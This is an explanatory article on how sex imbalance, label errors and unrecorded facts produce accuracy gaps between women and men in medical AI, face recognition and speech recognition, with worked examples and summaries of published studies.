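Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women arrive with similar symptoms, and 100 in each group are having a heart attack. Doctors recognise 80 of the men's heart attacks and 60 of the women's. The recorded risk is then 8% for men and 6% for women, and a model that fits the records perfectly will predict a lower risk for women. If the model detects nine in ten of the recorded cases and, because it learned from the doctors' labels, none of the cases they missed, it will detect 72 of the men's heart attacks and 54 of the women's.

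| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| True heart attacks | 100 | 100 |
| Heart attacks in the records | 80 | 60 |
| Heart attacks the model detects | 72 | 54 |
| False negative rate, judged by the records | 10% | 10% |
| True false negative rate | 28% | 46% |

If the model were tested against these records separately for women and men, it would appear equally accurate for both, even though it misses 46 women and 28 men. Doubling the number of women would not change any of the percentages.

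The missed cases are unlikely to be a random sample. *Gender-Based Disparities in the Evaluation and Management of Acute Coronary Syndromes* describes women as more likely than men to have symptoms such as breathlessness, vomiting and jaw pain, and doctors as more likely to blame other causes when a woman has no chest pain. A model could learn from these diagnoses that jaw pain and vomiting in a woman make a heart problem less likely. The harm depends on which diagnosis the developer uses as the label. The Leeds researchers could count misdiagnoses because someone later corrected the record, so labels based on the final diagnosis would contain fewer errors than labels based on the first.

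Measuring label errors directly requires a test that everyone takes, whether or not a doctor suspects anything. UK Biobank, a large British research collection, tested its volunteers' blood when they joined. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared those results with the medical records of 186,449 people. The records showed no diagnosis or treatment for 19% of people whose blood values were in the range for diabetes, 32% of those in the range for kidney disease and 62% of those in the range for anaemia. Some of those gaps may reflect a doctor's reasonable decision to leave a borderline result alone.

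Jeong and colleagues then trained two sets of models on the same patient histories, one with recorded diagnoses as labels and the other with blood results. They used each model to select the 10% of undiagnosed people most worth testing. Depending on the disease, the models trained on diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer people with blood results in the disease range than the other models did.

Women were not the main group disadvantaged in this study, which reported no significant difference between the sexes in how often doctors recorded the three conditions over the next five years. For anaemia, switching to the better labels raised the share of affected men that the model detected from 12% to 23%. Label bias depends on which cases doctors overlook, and in some diseases they may overlook men.

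Labels for medical scans can also be wrong because, in several large chest X-ray collections, software assigned them by reading radiologists' reports. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning* (2022) notes that in one collection the software's "no finding" label scored only 0.76 against radiologists' labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) found that the sex mix of the training scans affects the accuracy gap between women and men but doesn't fully account for it. Label errors may help explain the rest of the gap.

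### Facts that nobody records

Training data can have equal numbers of women and men and correct diagnoses, yet still lack information a model needs. Many mental health tools treat a fall in heart-rate variability, the small changes in time between heartbeats, as a sign of stress or anxiety. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* (Cho, 2026) explains that this variability also falls in the second half of the menstrual cycle. Without a record of where a woman is in her cycle, a model can mistake a normal monthly change for a symptom. Adding more women to the data wouldn't help unless the data also recorded their cycles.

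Schor and colleagues surveyed sources that researchers can use to build AI for women's health, and listed 75 repositories and datasets and 12 biobanks. All of Us, an American biobank, includes data from Fitbit fitness trackers, about 68% of which come from women. But they found no accessible data on the menstrual cycle in any repository or biobank. Most menstrual cycle data belong to the companies behind period-tracking apps. One of them, Flo, accepts requests from researchers but doesn't publish how it handles them.

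Data on menopause are scarce, though UK Biobank asked women their age at menopause and whether they used hormone replacement therapy, and an American study called SWAN followed women through midlife. Some datasets are specific to pregnancy, including heart recordings and ultrasound scans of the fetus, but pregnant women can be almost absent from general health datasets. Of the roughly 7,600 people in Jeong and colleagues' study whose blood tests were in the anaemia range, only 19 were pregnant or unsure whether they were.

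Cancer is the most common subject on the list, with at least 28 of the 87 sources. By contrast, Schor and colleagues found only three open collections of gynaecological images, all of them ultrasound scans, and no accessible images suited to research on endometriosis or adenomyosis, two common and painful conditions of the womb lining. The survey isn't exhaustive and left out private datasets, so a gap in it may mean only that the data are hard to find. Some sources didn't state how many women they included, and the survey left out a biobank at its compilers' own Amsterdam hospital partly for that reason.

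Sometimes the data include a measurement, but the same value means different things in women and men. Doctors use creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to judge how well the kidneys work. Women usually have less of it, so a reading that is normal for a man can indicate kidney trouble in a woman. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes how a score used to rank patients for liver transplants applied the same creatinine standard to both sexes. The score underestimated women's kidney problems and made women less likely to get a liver.

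### How often medical AI papers look at sex

Developers could catch some of these problems by stating how many women are in their data and reporting results by sex, but most don't. *Sex bias consideration in healthcare machine-learning research* (Talwar, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 papers that used machine learning to predict outcomes in rheumatoid arthritis, a joint disease about three times as common in women. On average, 74% of the patients were women, so men were the group at risk of being underrepresented. Forty-two papers did not mention sex bias. Three gave some breakdown of results by sex, and none tried to reduce bias.

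To arrive at those 52 papers, the reviewers had excluded 40 that didn't state the sex of their arthritis patients and two that studied only women. About two in five of the 94 papers therefore didn't report patients' sex. Even a breakdown by sex may not be very informative. One of the three compared 117 women with only 29 men, and another gave the sex of the patients behind each type of result but didn't show whether the model was equally accurate for both sexes.

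Women are underrepresented in the data used for heart research. *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* found that, for most published models that predict heart failure, researchers neither acknowledged this underrepresentation nor reported separate results for women.

Researchers who study fairness consider sex more often, but of the 467 papers on fairness in clinical AI that Liu and colleagues reviewed, only 51.6% examined sex or gender. Two-thirds of the papers used only public datasets, so their conclusions depend on who is included in those datasets. Eight relied on the UCI Heart Disease dataset, part of which dates from 1988. Schor and colleagues found relatively few women in this and other heart datasets.

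## Why a model makes more errors on the group it has seen less

Training adjusts a model to lower its average loss, the penalty for wrong outputs, over all the examples in the data. If *a* is women's share of those examples, the average is

*L* = *a* · *L*(women) + (1 − *a*) · *L*(men),

where *L*(women) and *L*(men) are the average losses on each sex. When *a* is small, errors on women hardly affect the total. If women are 20% of the data, an adjustment that lowers the loss on men by one point improves the average as long as it raises the loss on women by less than four points. If women are 5% of the data, the limit is 19 points.

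This matters only if the model has to give up accuracy on one sex to gain it on the other. If a model can fit both sexes well, doing so gives it the lowest average loss, whatever share of the training data each sex makes up.

### One cutoff for two sexes

A made-up example shows how the conflict can arise. Half the women and half the men are ill. Ill men average 10 on a blood marker and healthy men 6, while ill women average 7 and healthy women 3. Values in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The illness raises the marker by four points in both sexes, but an ill woman's typical value is only one point above a healthy man's.

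Suppose the model can learn only a single cutoff, *c*, and labels everyone above it as ill. Let Φ(*x*) be the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *x* standard deviations above its mean. The model then misses Φ(*c* − 10) of the ill men and Φ(*c* − 7) of the ill women, and wrongly flags Φ(6 − *c*) of the healthy men and Φ(3 − *c*) of the healthy women. With 80% men in the data, its overall error rate is

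0.4 [Φ(*c* − 10) + Φ(6 − *c*)] + 0.1 [Φ(*c* − 7) + Φ(3 − *c*)],

which is lowest at a cutoff of about 7.63. The table compares that cutoff with the best ones for other mixes, with percentages rounded to whole numbers.

| Training data | Best cutoff | Ill women missed | Healthy women flagged | Ill men missed | Healthy men flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men only | 8 | 84% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| 80% men | 7.63 | 74% | 0% | 1% | 5% |
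| Half women, half men | 6.5 | 31% | 0% | 0% | 31% |
| Any mix, with a cutoff for each sex | 5 for women, 8 for men | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

When men make up 80% of the dataset, the model is wrong about 37% of women and 3% of men. Its average error is just under 10%, so a developer who looked only at the average might think the model works well. Moving the cutoff to 6.5 would lower the error for women to 15% but raise it for men to 15%. Training doesn't make this change because it would raise the average error on this dataset from 10% to 15%.

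A dataset with equal numbers of women and men gives both groups the same error rate, but that rate is five times men's previous one. Nearly all mistakes about women are missed illnesses, while nearly all mistakes about men are false alarms. If a missed illness is worse than an unnecessary follow-up appointment, women still do worse with this dataset.

Collecting more patients in the same proportions would not help, because ten million patients who are 80% men give the same cutoff as ten thousand. Telling the model each patient's sex and letting it learn two cutoffs would help, even with few women in the data. If the model placed the women's cutoff halfway between the averages of five ill women and five healthy ones, its expected error on women would be 2.8%, compared with 2.3% for the ideal cutoff. The extra errors in this example come from using one cutoff for both sexes, and they fall more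 heavily on women because the data includes fewer of them.

### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, gave a general way to separate these causes. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random sample. They showed that a group's expected error is the sum of three parts:

- Bias is the error that comes from the model's typical prediction differing from the best possible one.
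- Variance is the error that comes from predictions changing between one sample and the next.
- Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction would make with the facts available.

The gap between women and men is then

| (*N*ʷ − *N*ᵐ) + (*B*ʷ − *B*ᵐ) + (*V*ʷ − *V*ᵐ) |,

where *N*, *B* and *V* stand for noise, bias and variance, and the small letters for women and men. In the blood test, the single cutoff creates bias. Learning a women's cutoff from only ten women adds a little variance. The remaining 2% is noise, because an ill woman with a value of 4 looks exactly like a healthy one.

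Each part of the error has its own remedy. A more flexible model can reduce bias, more examples of the group can reduce variance, and noise falls only if someone records another useful fact, such as a second blood test. Chen and colleagues also proved that when noise differs between two groups, a model can have equal expected error on both only if it gets more information or does worse than the best possible model on at least one of them.

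They tried the method on US census data for 32,561 people, using a model that predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The model did not receive people's sex. It missed 44.8% of the women who earned that much and 38.8% of the men, though the margins of error overlapped. Yet its overall error rate was 8.5 percentage points higher for men, so overall accuracy alone would have suggested that it worked better for women. Far fewer women than men earned over $50,000, so mistakes about high-earning women had little effect on women's overall error rate.

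When Chen and colleagues increased the training data from 1,000 people to 10,000, the gap between the shares of high-earning women and men that the model missed fell by 40%, which means that part of the gap was due to variance. Their fitted curves suggested that about four percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and only 15.7% of high-earning men, possibly because "manager" covers very different jobs. If so, finer job categories would help more than adding more women to the data.

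The result was different in a second test, on book reviews, where a model that predicted a reviewer's rating from the text had a mean squared error of 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. Chen and colleagues estimated that more reviews of books by the less represented gender might eliminate the gap.

In preliminary trials, training a separate model for each group raised the error rates of both groups. Each model had fewer examples because it could no longer learn from the other group's. In the blood test, a few women were enough because there was only one number to learn, but a model with 105 inputs, like the one for income, needs much more data.

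### How much each extra example helps

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, wrote a formula for how a group's loss depends on the numbers of people in the data:

loss of group *g* ≈ σ² · *n*(*g*)^(−*p*) + τ² · *n*^(−*q*) + δ.

Here *n*(*g*) is the number of examples from the group and *n* is the total. The first term shrinks only when examples from the group are added, the second shrinks when examples from any group are added, and δ is the error that remains however much data there is. The other quantities describe how large the first two terms are and how quickly they shrink, and most of these quantities can differ between groups.

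Suppose a model predicts salaries, and each extra year of experience adds the same amount to everyone's pay, but women start from a lower base. The model can learn the yearly increase from data on both sexes, but it can learn women's starting pay only from data on women. In Rolf and colleagues' linear model, the extra error from not knowing a group's starting point shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*(*g*), where *n*(*g*) is the number of people from that group in the training data, so the first hundred women reduce this error far more than the next hundred.

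That diminishing return has a surprising consequence. If two groups are equally hard to learn about, the training set that gives the lowest average loss for the whole population contains more of the smaller group than the population does. When *p* is 1, the ideal shares are proportional to the square roots of the population shares. Women make up about 34% of Americans with acute coronary syndrome, for instance, so their ideal share of the training data would be

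√0.34 / (√0.34 + √0.66) ≈ 42%.

Adding more data from women would then improve the average results as well as the results for women. The single-cutoff blood test doesn't follow this formula, because its errors depend on the proportions of women and men in the data and don't shrink as the data grow. The formula suits models flexible enough to become more accurate for women without becoming less accurate for men.

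Rolf and colleagues tested this on five datasets, changing the mix of groups while keeping the total size constant. In one image task, a model had to decide whether the animal or vehicle in a picture moved by air or by land, with animals and vehicles as the two groups. The model's performance on each group depended almost entirely on the number of training examples from that group. The average loss rose sharply once animals made up less than 10% of the training pictures.

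The same census income data gave nearly the opposite result when the groups were women and men. According to the fitted curve, having ten times as many women in the same total number of people would reduce the women-only term by about 4%, while having ten times as many people of either sex would reduce the shared term by about 74%. Rolf and colleagues warned against taking such estimates literally, since quite different values can fit the data about as well. Still, their model could get most of the benefit of additional income data from either sex.

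### When a shortage does no harm

If ill women averaged 10 on the blood test and healthy women 6, as men do, the best cutoff would be 8 for any mix of men and women, so a model trained only on men would work equally well on women. In this case, σ in the formula is zero, and Rolf and colleagues showed that every mix gives the same average loss.

Inaccurate inputs can also lead to larger errors for the smaller group. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) gives an example in which one straight line describes the true relationship for everybody. If the inputs are measured with random error, the line that best fits the pooled data is too flat, and it can lie closer to the truth for the larger group.

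Developers rarely know beforehand whether the same pattern holds for women and men. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, proposed examining the model to find out. A model converts each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, before it gives its answer. The researchers predicted that the mix of groups in later training would matter only if the model represented those groups differently.

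The first test of this used handwritten digits coloured red or green, which a model had to sort into odd and even. Colour has nothing to do with whether a number is odd, and a model trained on one colour handled the other almost perfectly. The digits themselves do matter, and when the later training data included few digits over five, accuracy on those digits fell sharply.

They also proved a limit on how much accuracy on women can change when developers retrain only a model's last layer on data with a different share of women. The limit depends on ε, which measures how far apart the model's representations of women and men with the same correct label are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. Accuracy on women can change by at most 2ε plus any change in overall accuracy. If ε is 0.01, 2ε is two percentage points.

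In two large models for reading chest X-rays, balancing the data by gender had little effect, while balancing it by the type of view raised average accuracy by two or three points. People commonly add more data from a group because it was rare in the original data, the model did poorly on it, or its labels were unbalanced, but none of these three conditions reliably predicted when more data would help. Alloula and colleagues noted that most of the effects they found were small and that all their tasks had only two possible answers. They also worried that people would use the finding as an excuse not to collect data on marginalised groups.

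### Faces

The best-known test of gender gaps in face analysis is Gender Shades, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They gathered photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each person's gender and skin type. They then used the photographs to test products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classified faces as female or male. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

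Buolamwini and Gebru tested finished products, so they could not trace the errors to a shortage of darker-skinned women in the training data. The companies' response provides some evidence that the shortage was a cause. According to Rolf and colleagues, the companies collected more data on the groups with high error rates, and this often raised overall accuracy too.

Gender Shades tested gender classification, but writers often cite it as proof that face recognition is biased. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) objected to this use of it in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A gender classifier assigns one photograph to a category. A recognition system compares two photographs, scores their similarity, and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. It can wrongly match two different people, or fail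 to match two pictures of the same person.

That threshold works much like the cutoff in the blood test. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* explains that a system normally has one threshold for everybody because it cannot adjust its settings to the person in the photograph. If pictures of two different women tend to get higher similarity scores than pictures of two different men, the same threshold will produce more false matches among women.

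Grother and colleagues tested 189 algorithms on 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people. False matches were consistently more common among women than men across algorithms and datasets, though the difference was smaller than the one between races. In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, the Security Industry Association, a trade group, cites one example from the results, with a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men. The association notes that both rates are low. But a system that searches a database of thousands of people makes thousands of comparisons for each face, so a fourfold difference in a small rate can produce a noticeable difference in false alarms.

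More recent results still show the gap. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) reports the false match rates of an algorithm from March 2023, with one threshold used worldwide. The rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. Those two groups differ in age and birthplace as well as sex, so the contrast exaggerates the effect of sex. Among Nigerians in the same age group, women's rate was roughly three to eight times men's. It was about 1 in 850 for women and 1 in 2,750 for men aged 20 to 35, and 1 in 72 for women and about 1 in 590 for men over 65.

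It is less clear that a shortage of women in the training photographs causes women's higher false match rates. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists underrepresentation in training images as a possible cause of differences between groups, but it gives the physical similarity of faces as the main reason for false matches. Most algorithms have high false match rates on East Asian faces, but some from Chinese developers have low ones, which suggests that the choice of training photographs has a large effect on differences by birthplace. NIST found no such reversal for sex. Perhaps all the developers had too few women in their data, or perhaps women's photographs are harder to tell apart for some other reason. NIST tests the algorithms without access to their training data, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

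The gap isn't inevitable, whatever its cause. Grother and colleagues found no detectable difference in false alarms between demographic groups for some highly accurate search algorithms. According to NIST, the most equitable algorithms in that kind of search were also among the most accurate.

Adding women to the database that the system searches can even increase their risk of a false match, because every additional person of the same sex, age and background is another chance for one. NIST's test database contains about 94,000 women born in East Asia and 28,000 born in Eastern Europe. With one algorithm, false matches were about 200 times as common for the East Asian women as for the Eastern European women. Their larger numbers could account for a factor of about three, and the algorithm's difficulty in telling them apart would have to explain the rest.

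A false match can lead to an arrest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, spent 11 hours in detention over a carjacking. Surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Her arrest was one of at least nine wrongful arrests linked to face recognition that had been documented in the United States by March 2026.

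### Voices

Early evidence on speech recognition was mixed. In 2017, the linguist Rachael Tatman tested YouTube's automatic captions on speakers of five English dialects and found the captions were less accurate for women. Later that year, she and Conner Kasten tested YouTube and Microsoft's Bing Speech on American speakers and found no reliable difference in accuracy between women and men for either system.

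In several recent tests, systems have recognised women's speech better than men's. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. *Evaluating Multichannel Speech Enhancement Algorithms at the Phoneme Scale Across Genders* (2025) reports a lower rate for women when background noise was at least as loud as the speech. There was no significant difference when the speech was clearly louder than the noise.

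*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) reports higher word error rates for men in every analysis and every system, though only some of the differences were statistically significant. The study was mainly about dialect and used age and gender as control variables.

The largest gap is in the Fair-speech dataset, where men's word error rate was about twice women's. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) questions this result because the gap is much larger than in comparable studies. Some groups in Fair-speech include too few speakers for a reliable comparison, and a few unusually difficult recordings could greatly change a group's average. Having too few people in the test data can therefore create an apparent gap or hide a real one, even if the model stays the same.

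These results don't mean that speech systems were trained on more women than men. In Rolf and colleagues' formula, δ is the part of a group's error that no amount of data can remove. A group with fewer recordings can still have the lower error rate if its δ is small enough. If women's recordings in these tests were easier to transcribe, women could have had the lower error rate even with a smaller share of the training data.

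## Sex differences in the accuracy of medical AI

Discussions of whether a shortage of women in training data makes medical AI less accurate for them usually start with an experiment on chest X-rays. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained the same kind of model many times, changing the share of women in the training images. They used a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, labeled for 14 conditions, including pneumonia, hernia and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). They then checked their results on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 images from Stanford.

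Images of women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. Women and men had equal numbers of cases of each disease, so the model couldn't learn that a disease was typical of one sex. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random selections of images and tried three network designs.

The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Models trained only on men were consistently less accurate for women than models trained only on women, and the reverse was true for men. Average accuracy for women was significantly lower when women made up 25% of the training data than when they made up 50%, but raising their share from 50% to 100% made no significant difference. Models trained on the balanced data were as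 accurate for men as models trained only on men.

The harmful mixes were more extreme than the collections they came from, since women account for 43.5% of the NIH images and about 40% of CheXpert's. In *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches* (2022), Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues described the loss of accuracy in the 2020 experiment as not large. When they trained models to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays with 11 different mixes of women and men, the mix had only a slight effect, and patients' ages mattered more consistently.

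The AUC can also hide a large sex difference in missed illness, because it ignores the cutoff above which a model classifies someone as ill. In the earlier blood-test example, using the same cutoff for both sexes missed 74% of ill women and 1% of ill men. The AUC would still be 0.998 for each sex, because ill people almost always scored higher than healthy people of the same sex.

### Anatomy or the dataset?

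*Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar experiment on the same two collections, with training sets that were 0%, 50% or 100% female. Some NIH patients had as many as 184 scans, so the researchers used only one per patient, choosing one that showed disease where possible.

The number of women in the training data was not the only cause of the accuracy gap between the sexes. If it had been, models would have been more accurate for whichever sex was in the majority, which didn't happen for most combinations of disease and dataset. On the NIH chest X-rays, models detected pneumothorax better in men even after training only on women. On CheXpert, they detected it better in women, whatever the sex ratio of the training data.

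One proposed explanation was that breast tissue can hide part of the lungs on an X-ray. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that this makes women's scans harder for human radiologists to read too. Weng and colleagues tested the idea by cutting off the bottom two-fifths of every image, which removed the breasts. Accuracy fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. The reversal between datasets also counts against anatomy as the main cause, since breast tissue should have a similar effect in both.

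They then trained pneumothorax models on one collection and tested them on the other. A large gap between women and men appeared only when the test images came from the NIH, whichever collection the model was trained on. Something about the NIH images or their labels must therefore have contributed to the gap.

One possible explanation is chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), which are visible on later X-rays. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that in both collections, models were more likely to classify patients without drains as free of pneumothorax. The models did poorly on patients who had a collapsed lung but no drain, who most need a diagnosis. If a larger share of the ill men than of the ill women in a test set already had drains, a model would appear better at detecting pneumothorax in men.

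*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that a model performed better on men in all the public collections it covered, including CheXpert. Weng and colleagues saw the sex difference reverse between datasets, but they were looking at a particular disease and selection of scans, so neither result gives a general rule for chest X-rays.

### Skin, joints, hearts and brains

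Results for other kinds of scan are mixed. In *Dataset Distribution Impacts Model Fairness* (2024), models for skin lesions were more accurate for men when men made up most or all of the training data, and about equally accurate for both sexes when the data were balanced. But models trained only on women were less accurate for women than for men. Alloula and colleagues cite other work in which accuracy on women's medical images stayed level or fell as women's share of the training data rose.

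For knee ultrasound, *Evaluating the impact of sex bias on AI models in musculoskeletal ultrasound* found that training only on men gave worse results than training only on women or on both. However, the models trained only on women raised more false alarms on men. For heart ultrasound, *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) reports slightly better average performance for women even though there was less data on them, but the difference could be due to chance.

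Models for detecting Alzheimer's disease showed a clearer advantage for women. In *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection*, Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023) trained models on each of ten overlapping samples from a collection of brain scans. Each sample had 432 people, including 126 with the disease, and equal numbers of women and men of similar ages. On average, the models missed 16% of the women with Alzheimer's and 29% of the men. They also raised fewer false alarms for women.

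The women's Alzheimer's was not clearly more advanced than the men's on three clinical scores. The brain areas that influenced the models' decisions varied more among men, which may mean that the disease is harder to recognise in men's scans. But each test set included only 18 people with Alzheimer's, and the samples for all 50 models came from the same pool of 573 people, so the size of the gap is less certain than the statistical tests suggest.

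*The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling* (Elleaume, Vieira and colleagues, 2026) tested much more extreme imbalances. Its models estimate the normal range for measurements of 167 brain regions, given a person's age and sex, so that doctors could spot unusual values. The researchers trained the models on groups of 5 to 692 healthy people, with ratios of women to men from 10:1 to 1:10. They compared the results with those of a model trained on everyone available.

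The models made slightly smaller errors for whichever sex was in the majority. A 10:1 ratio in either direction raised the average error by less than 0.1 standard deviations, while including too many younger people raised it by just over 1. The sex ratio had no significant overall effect on how many brain regions the models flagged as abnormal. A second dataset showed a similar pattern.

One likely reason is that these models account directly for each person's sex, like the blood test with a separate cutoff for each sex. A model that reads X-rays without being given the patient's sex has a harder task. The brain models also describe healthy people, so the result doesn't show that a diagnostic model would perform equally well if trained on ten men for every woman.

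### When sex becomes a sign of disease

A model can be less accurate for women even when they make up half of its training data. If most of the ill patients in the data are men, the model can learn to treat signs of being male as signs of disease. This shortcut predicts the labels in the training data without detecting the illness.

Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, tested this with photoacoustic tomography, which sends light into the body and builds an image from the sound that comes back. They trained models to detect peripheral artery disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the limbs, from images of calf muscles. Each training set had 24 women and 24 men, and 24 of these 48 people were ill. Only the distribution of illness between the sexes varied from set to set. The last column of the table, calculated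 here from the other figures, gives the accuracy of labelling every man ill and every woman healthy.

| Ill men per ill woman | Healthy women | Ill women | Healthy men | Ill men | Accuracy of judging by sex alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 50% |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 67% |
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 83% |
| No ill women | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 100% |

The rule looks more accurate as the imbalance grows, but it misses every ill woman. On a test set where illness was equally common in both sexes, its accuracy would fall back to 50%.

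When every ill person in the training set was a man, the models' AUC was 0.21 lower on a balanced test set than on one with the same imbalance as the training data. Models trained on balanced data performed about equally well on every test set. As the training data became more imbalanced, the models generally became more likely to miss the disease in women than in men.

Knopp and colleagues also showed that the disease model could have used sex as a shortcut. A model trained to tell women from men by their calf images had an AUC of 0.75, nearly as high as the 0.79 for detecting the disease. When the researchers retrained only the last layer of the disease model to identify sex, it reached 0.74. The study included only 147 people, so all these figures have wide margins of error.

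Similar imbalances exist in real collections. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) reports that in PadChest, a Spanish collection, 21.8% of men's X-rays show signs of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, compared with 6.8% of women's. That ratio, about three to one, is within the range that Knopp and colleagues tested. Some of the difference may reflect a real difference in how common the disease is, and doctors legitimately consider a patient's sex when judging risk. But a model may rely on sex instead of signs of lung damage, and so miss women who have the disease.

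### Models that learn from scans and reports

Many newer medical models learn from images paired with text. CheXzero, for example, learned from chest X-rays and radiologists' reports on them, without a separate list of diagnoses. To check for pneumonia, it compares an X-ray with one sentence saying the patient has pneumonia and another saying the patient doesn't.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 images from CheXpert. The model was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, but it missed disease in women more often than in men, and this gap was larger than the radiologists'. A second model, KAD, gave similar results.

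The researchers also tested CheXzero on 39,053 PadChest images labelled by physicians. The rate of missed findings differed between women and men by more than five percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. The largest difference was 24.1 points, for multiple lung nodules, though only 102 images showed them. Differences between age groups were larger.

Women account for 48% of the images in CheXzero's training collection, so a shortage of women is not an obvious explanation. A similar share was enough in the experiment by Larrazabal and colleagues. Errors in the test labels are also a less likely cause here than in the NIH collection, because radiologists labelled the CheXpert test images directly, while software extracted the NIH labels from reports.

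Yang and colleagues suspected that CheXzero's ability to recognise sex contributed to the gap. They could predict a patient's sex from the model's internal representation of an X-ray with an AUC of 0.92. This doesn't show that the model used that information, and radiologists could often tell a patient's sex from an X-ray too. Adding the patient's sex to the text reduced bias for some findings, such as lung opacity, but not for pneumonia. Using the same cutoff for everyone may also have contributed to the gap, as in the blood-test example.

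### Liver disease and other predictions from records

The same problems can affect models that use test results instead of images. In *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms*, Straw and Wu (2022) studied a widely used Indian dataset of 583 patients, of whom 142 were women. They rebuilt four common kinds of model that predict liver disease from blood tests, and trained and tested each 100 times. They then added artificial records, generated from those of real patients, until the numbers of women and men were equal. The table shows the false negative rate for women minus the rate for men, in percentage points.

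| Type of model | Original sex mix | Equal numbers of women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| Random forest | 21.0 | 12.9 |
| Naive Bayes | 19.3 | 19.8 |
| Support vector machine | 2.6 | −4.6 |

Average accuracy concealed the problem. With the original sex mix, logistic regression correctly classified 73.3% of women and 70.5% of men. It missed a much larger share of ill women than of ill men, but fewer false alarms among healthy women offset those errors.

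Balancing the sexes in the data reduced the gap for one model, widened it for another, hardly changed it for a third and reversed it for the fourth. One possible reason is that the artificial records changed more than the number of women. In the original data, 65% of women and 73% of men had liver disease. In the balanced data, 31% of women and 54% of men did, so being male had become a stronger clue to illness. The researchers also now ranked a patient's sex as one of the two most useful pieces of information. They thought this might reflect real biological differences, but the models could also have been using sex as a shortcut.

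*Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* found that heart disease models tended to predict disease too often in men and too rarely in women. Men had a significantly higher false positive rate in 13 of 16 experiments.

The gap can be much smaller than in the liver data. In *Mitigating Sex Bias in Audio Data-driven COPD and COVID-19 Breathing Pattern Detection*, a model used to detect respiratory disease from audio recordings missed 12.0% of cases in women and 7.8% in men. After the researchers corrected for bias, it missed 4.2% in women and 4.6% in men.

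Training a separate model for women doesn't always help. *Artificial intelligence predicts sex-specific risk of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease* reports that separate models for predicting fatty liver disease risk worked well for men but less well for women. It suggests the data lacked risk factors specific to women, such as number of pregnancies, diabetes during pregnancy and menopause.

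### Language models and diagnosis

Language models learn about illness from text, so they can come to associate diseases with a particular sex without seeing a patient's records. In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 short patient cases across 44 medical specialties, designed so that the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. They used the cases to test GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

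When the patient's sex was left out and the models had to choose one, GPT-4o mini chose female 70% of the time, DeepSeek 61%, Claude 59% and Gemini 36%. All four always chose female for psychiatry and male for cardiology. When the models could decline to answer, GPT-4o mini always declined, and the others declined in 58% to 84% of cases.

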